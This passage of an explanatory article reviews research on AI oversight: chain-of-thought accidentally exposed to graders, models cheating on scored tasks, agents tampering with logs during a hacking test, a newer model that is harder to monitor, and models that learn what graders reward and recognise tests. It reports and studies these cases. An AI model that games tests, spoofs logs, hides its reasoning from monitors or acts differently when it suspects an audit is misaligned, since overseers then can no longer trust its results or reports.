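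The safety organisation Redwood Research criticised the company's procedures in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. It argued that inspecting 100 random inputs to the reward code would probably have caught the problem. At an error rate of 8%, a sample of that size would miss the problem only about once in 4,000 tries. But an earlier error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than 0.01% of episodes, so the same inspection would miss it at least 99% of the time. Redwood Research also suggested changing only the reasoning in sampled episodes to see whether the reward changes, a test that could run at scale.

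The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. OpenAI then built a system to scan its past training runs and found that some of its graders had also received the reasoning. For one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the training episodes.

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. Access to the reasoning made no measurable difference to the graders' scores, and a measure of how well monitors could use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. For GPT-5.4 Instant, OpenAI also repeated the training as a control and found that the measure was unaffected. Such control runs are rare, and OpenAI did not do one for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

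Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI but describes a case that OpenAI's checks could miss. If the model mentioned a wish for power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the reward only in those, about 15 episodes per million would be penalized (the review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of an arithmetic error). In a very large training run, this could teach the model not to mention such aims while hardly changing the overall measures.

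### Cheating on scored tasks

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

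METR was trying to measure the model's *time horizon*, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

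METR considers none of these figures robust. Still, a scorer that missed the cheating would have given the model a time horizon more than twenty times as long, which gives some idea of how strong the incentive to cheat can be on tasks like these.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a hacking test called ExploitGym. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings, the agents developed a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours, then worked together for days to make the scorer accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

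According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the agents apparently wanted to understand how the scorer worked, and 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. The audit game models the check's error rate as fixed, but an agent that can alter the logs or transcripts behind a verdict can change that rate.

Both cases come from evaluations, so neither shows that training rewards caused the cheating. METR has since called for independent investigations, partly to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

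Outside evaluators also depend on the developer for access. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that relied on private information.

### When a newer model sets off fewer alarms

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring worked and that the model had not learned to hide its intentions. METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to evade detection.

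OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI also found that Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

The drop in flags is therefore ambiguous. Suppose the older model misbehaves 100 times and the monitor flags 80 of those cases. If the monitor flags only 40 cases from the newer model, that model may have misbehaved 50 times with the same 80% detection rate, or 100 times with a 40% detection rate.

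Other results suggest that at least some of the improvement is real. OpenAI reports that Astra took fewer destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office tasks, where misbehaviour can be visible without reading the model's reasoning. It also says the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade monitors. However, *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card as reporting a decrease in the standard monitoring tests as well.

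Training rewards may not be responsible for the decrease. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had earlier found that reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use did not seem to make reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. Astra also reportedly has a new architecture that does some of its reasoning in a form other than ordinary language (Fortune, *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture*, 2026). OpenAI researchers responded that the company had limited its use of this technique.

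OpenAI has also published a rule that if staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a security alert is false, they halt the process that caused it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Under this rule, an unresolved alarm interrupts the developer's work, so there is no need to penalise the monitor for raising it. How well this works depends on the number of false alarms.

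### What models learn about their graders

A model can learn to do what its grader rewards without learning why its developer wants that behaviour. To measure this, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, graders prefer a certain coding style while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. In the second copy's documents, the preferences are reversed.

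The *grader gap* is the difference in how often the two copies use the style. If the first uses it 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training. It tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities stayed near zero.

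They also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool and then could not finish the work without it. The later checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on whether the documents said graders reward honesty or task completion. The earlier checkpoint was much less affected.

Like Becker's offender, these models responded to rules they had only read about. A developer could perhaps use this to deter misbehaviour without penalising it often, but a false belief about what graders reward could also make a model less honest.

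In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic reports using a tool that translates the model's internal activity into text to look for signs that the model was thinking about its grader. In coding environments where the grader was easy to exploit, these signs became more common during training. Anthropic studied a slightly different version of the model.

When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with graders, the model spent less time promoting its own good conduct and saying that it was following instructions, and its reward fell. The changes were mostly in presentation, and Anthropic saw no large increase in misbehaviour. A principal who judged this model by its explanations would still partly be measuring what it had learned about pleasing graders.

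### Knowing when an audit will happen

A solver that can predict its audits can misbehave the rest of the time, and current models often recognise tests.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen and Nitishinskaya at OpenAI studied the same stage of o3's training. Although this stage included no alignment training, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it might be in one rose from 2% to 20.6%. They also measured a broader category, *metagaming*: any reasoning about grading or oversight that goes beyond the story in the prompt.

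The table compares the model at the end of this stage with the version OpenAI released, after alignment training.

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misbehaviour before | Misbehaviour after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admit that a coding task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Answer questions when a high score would block deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
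| Record readings that break a limit | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means that the model stopped thinking about oversight or only that it stopped writing about it. The second possibility is realistic, since internal measurements suggested that Mythos Preview suspected it was being tested in about 29% of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this down, according to Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*.

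In ordinary use, models rarely write about oversight. OpenAI confirmed such writing in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of responses in a sample of ChatGPT traffic. These rates come from different models and are based only on written reasoning, so they cannot be compared directly with the rates in tests. But they are consistent with models behaving differently when they see signs of an evaluation.

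For Mythos 5, Anthropic compared several ways to measure whether the model recognised a test. The measures agreed only weakly, though all gave higher readings for more suspicious scenarios. Tests based on real coding sessions aroused the least suspicion. One measure of internal activity barely distinguished these tests from actual use, but the text-translation tool and direct questions to the model still did.
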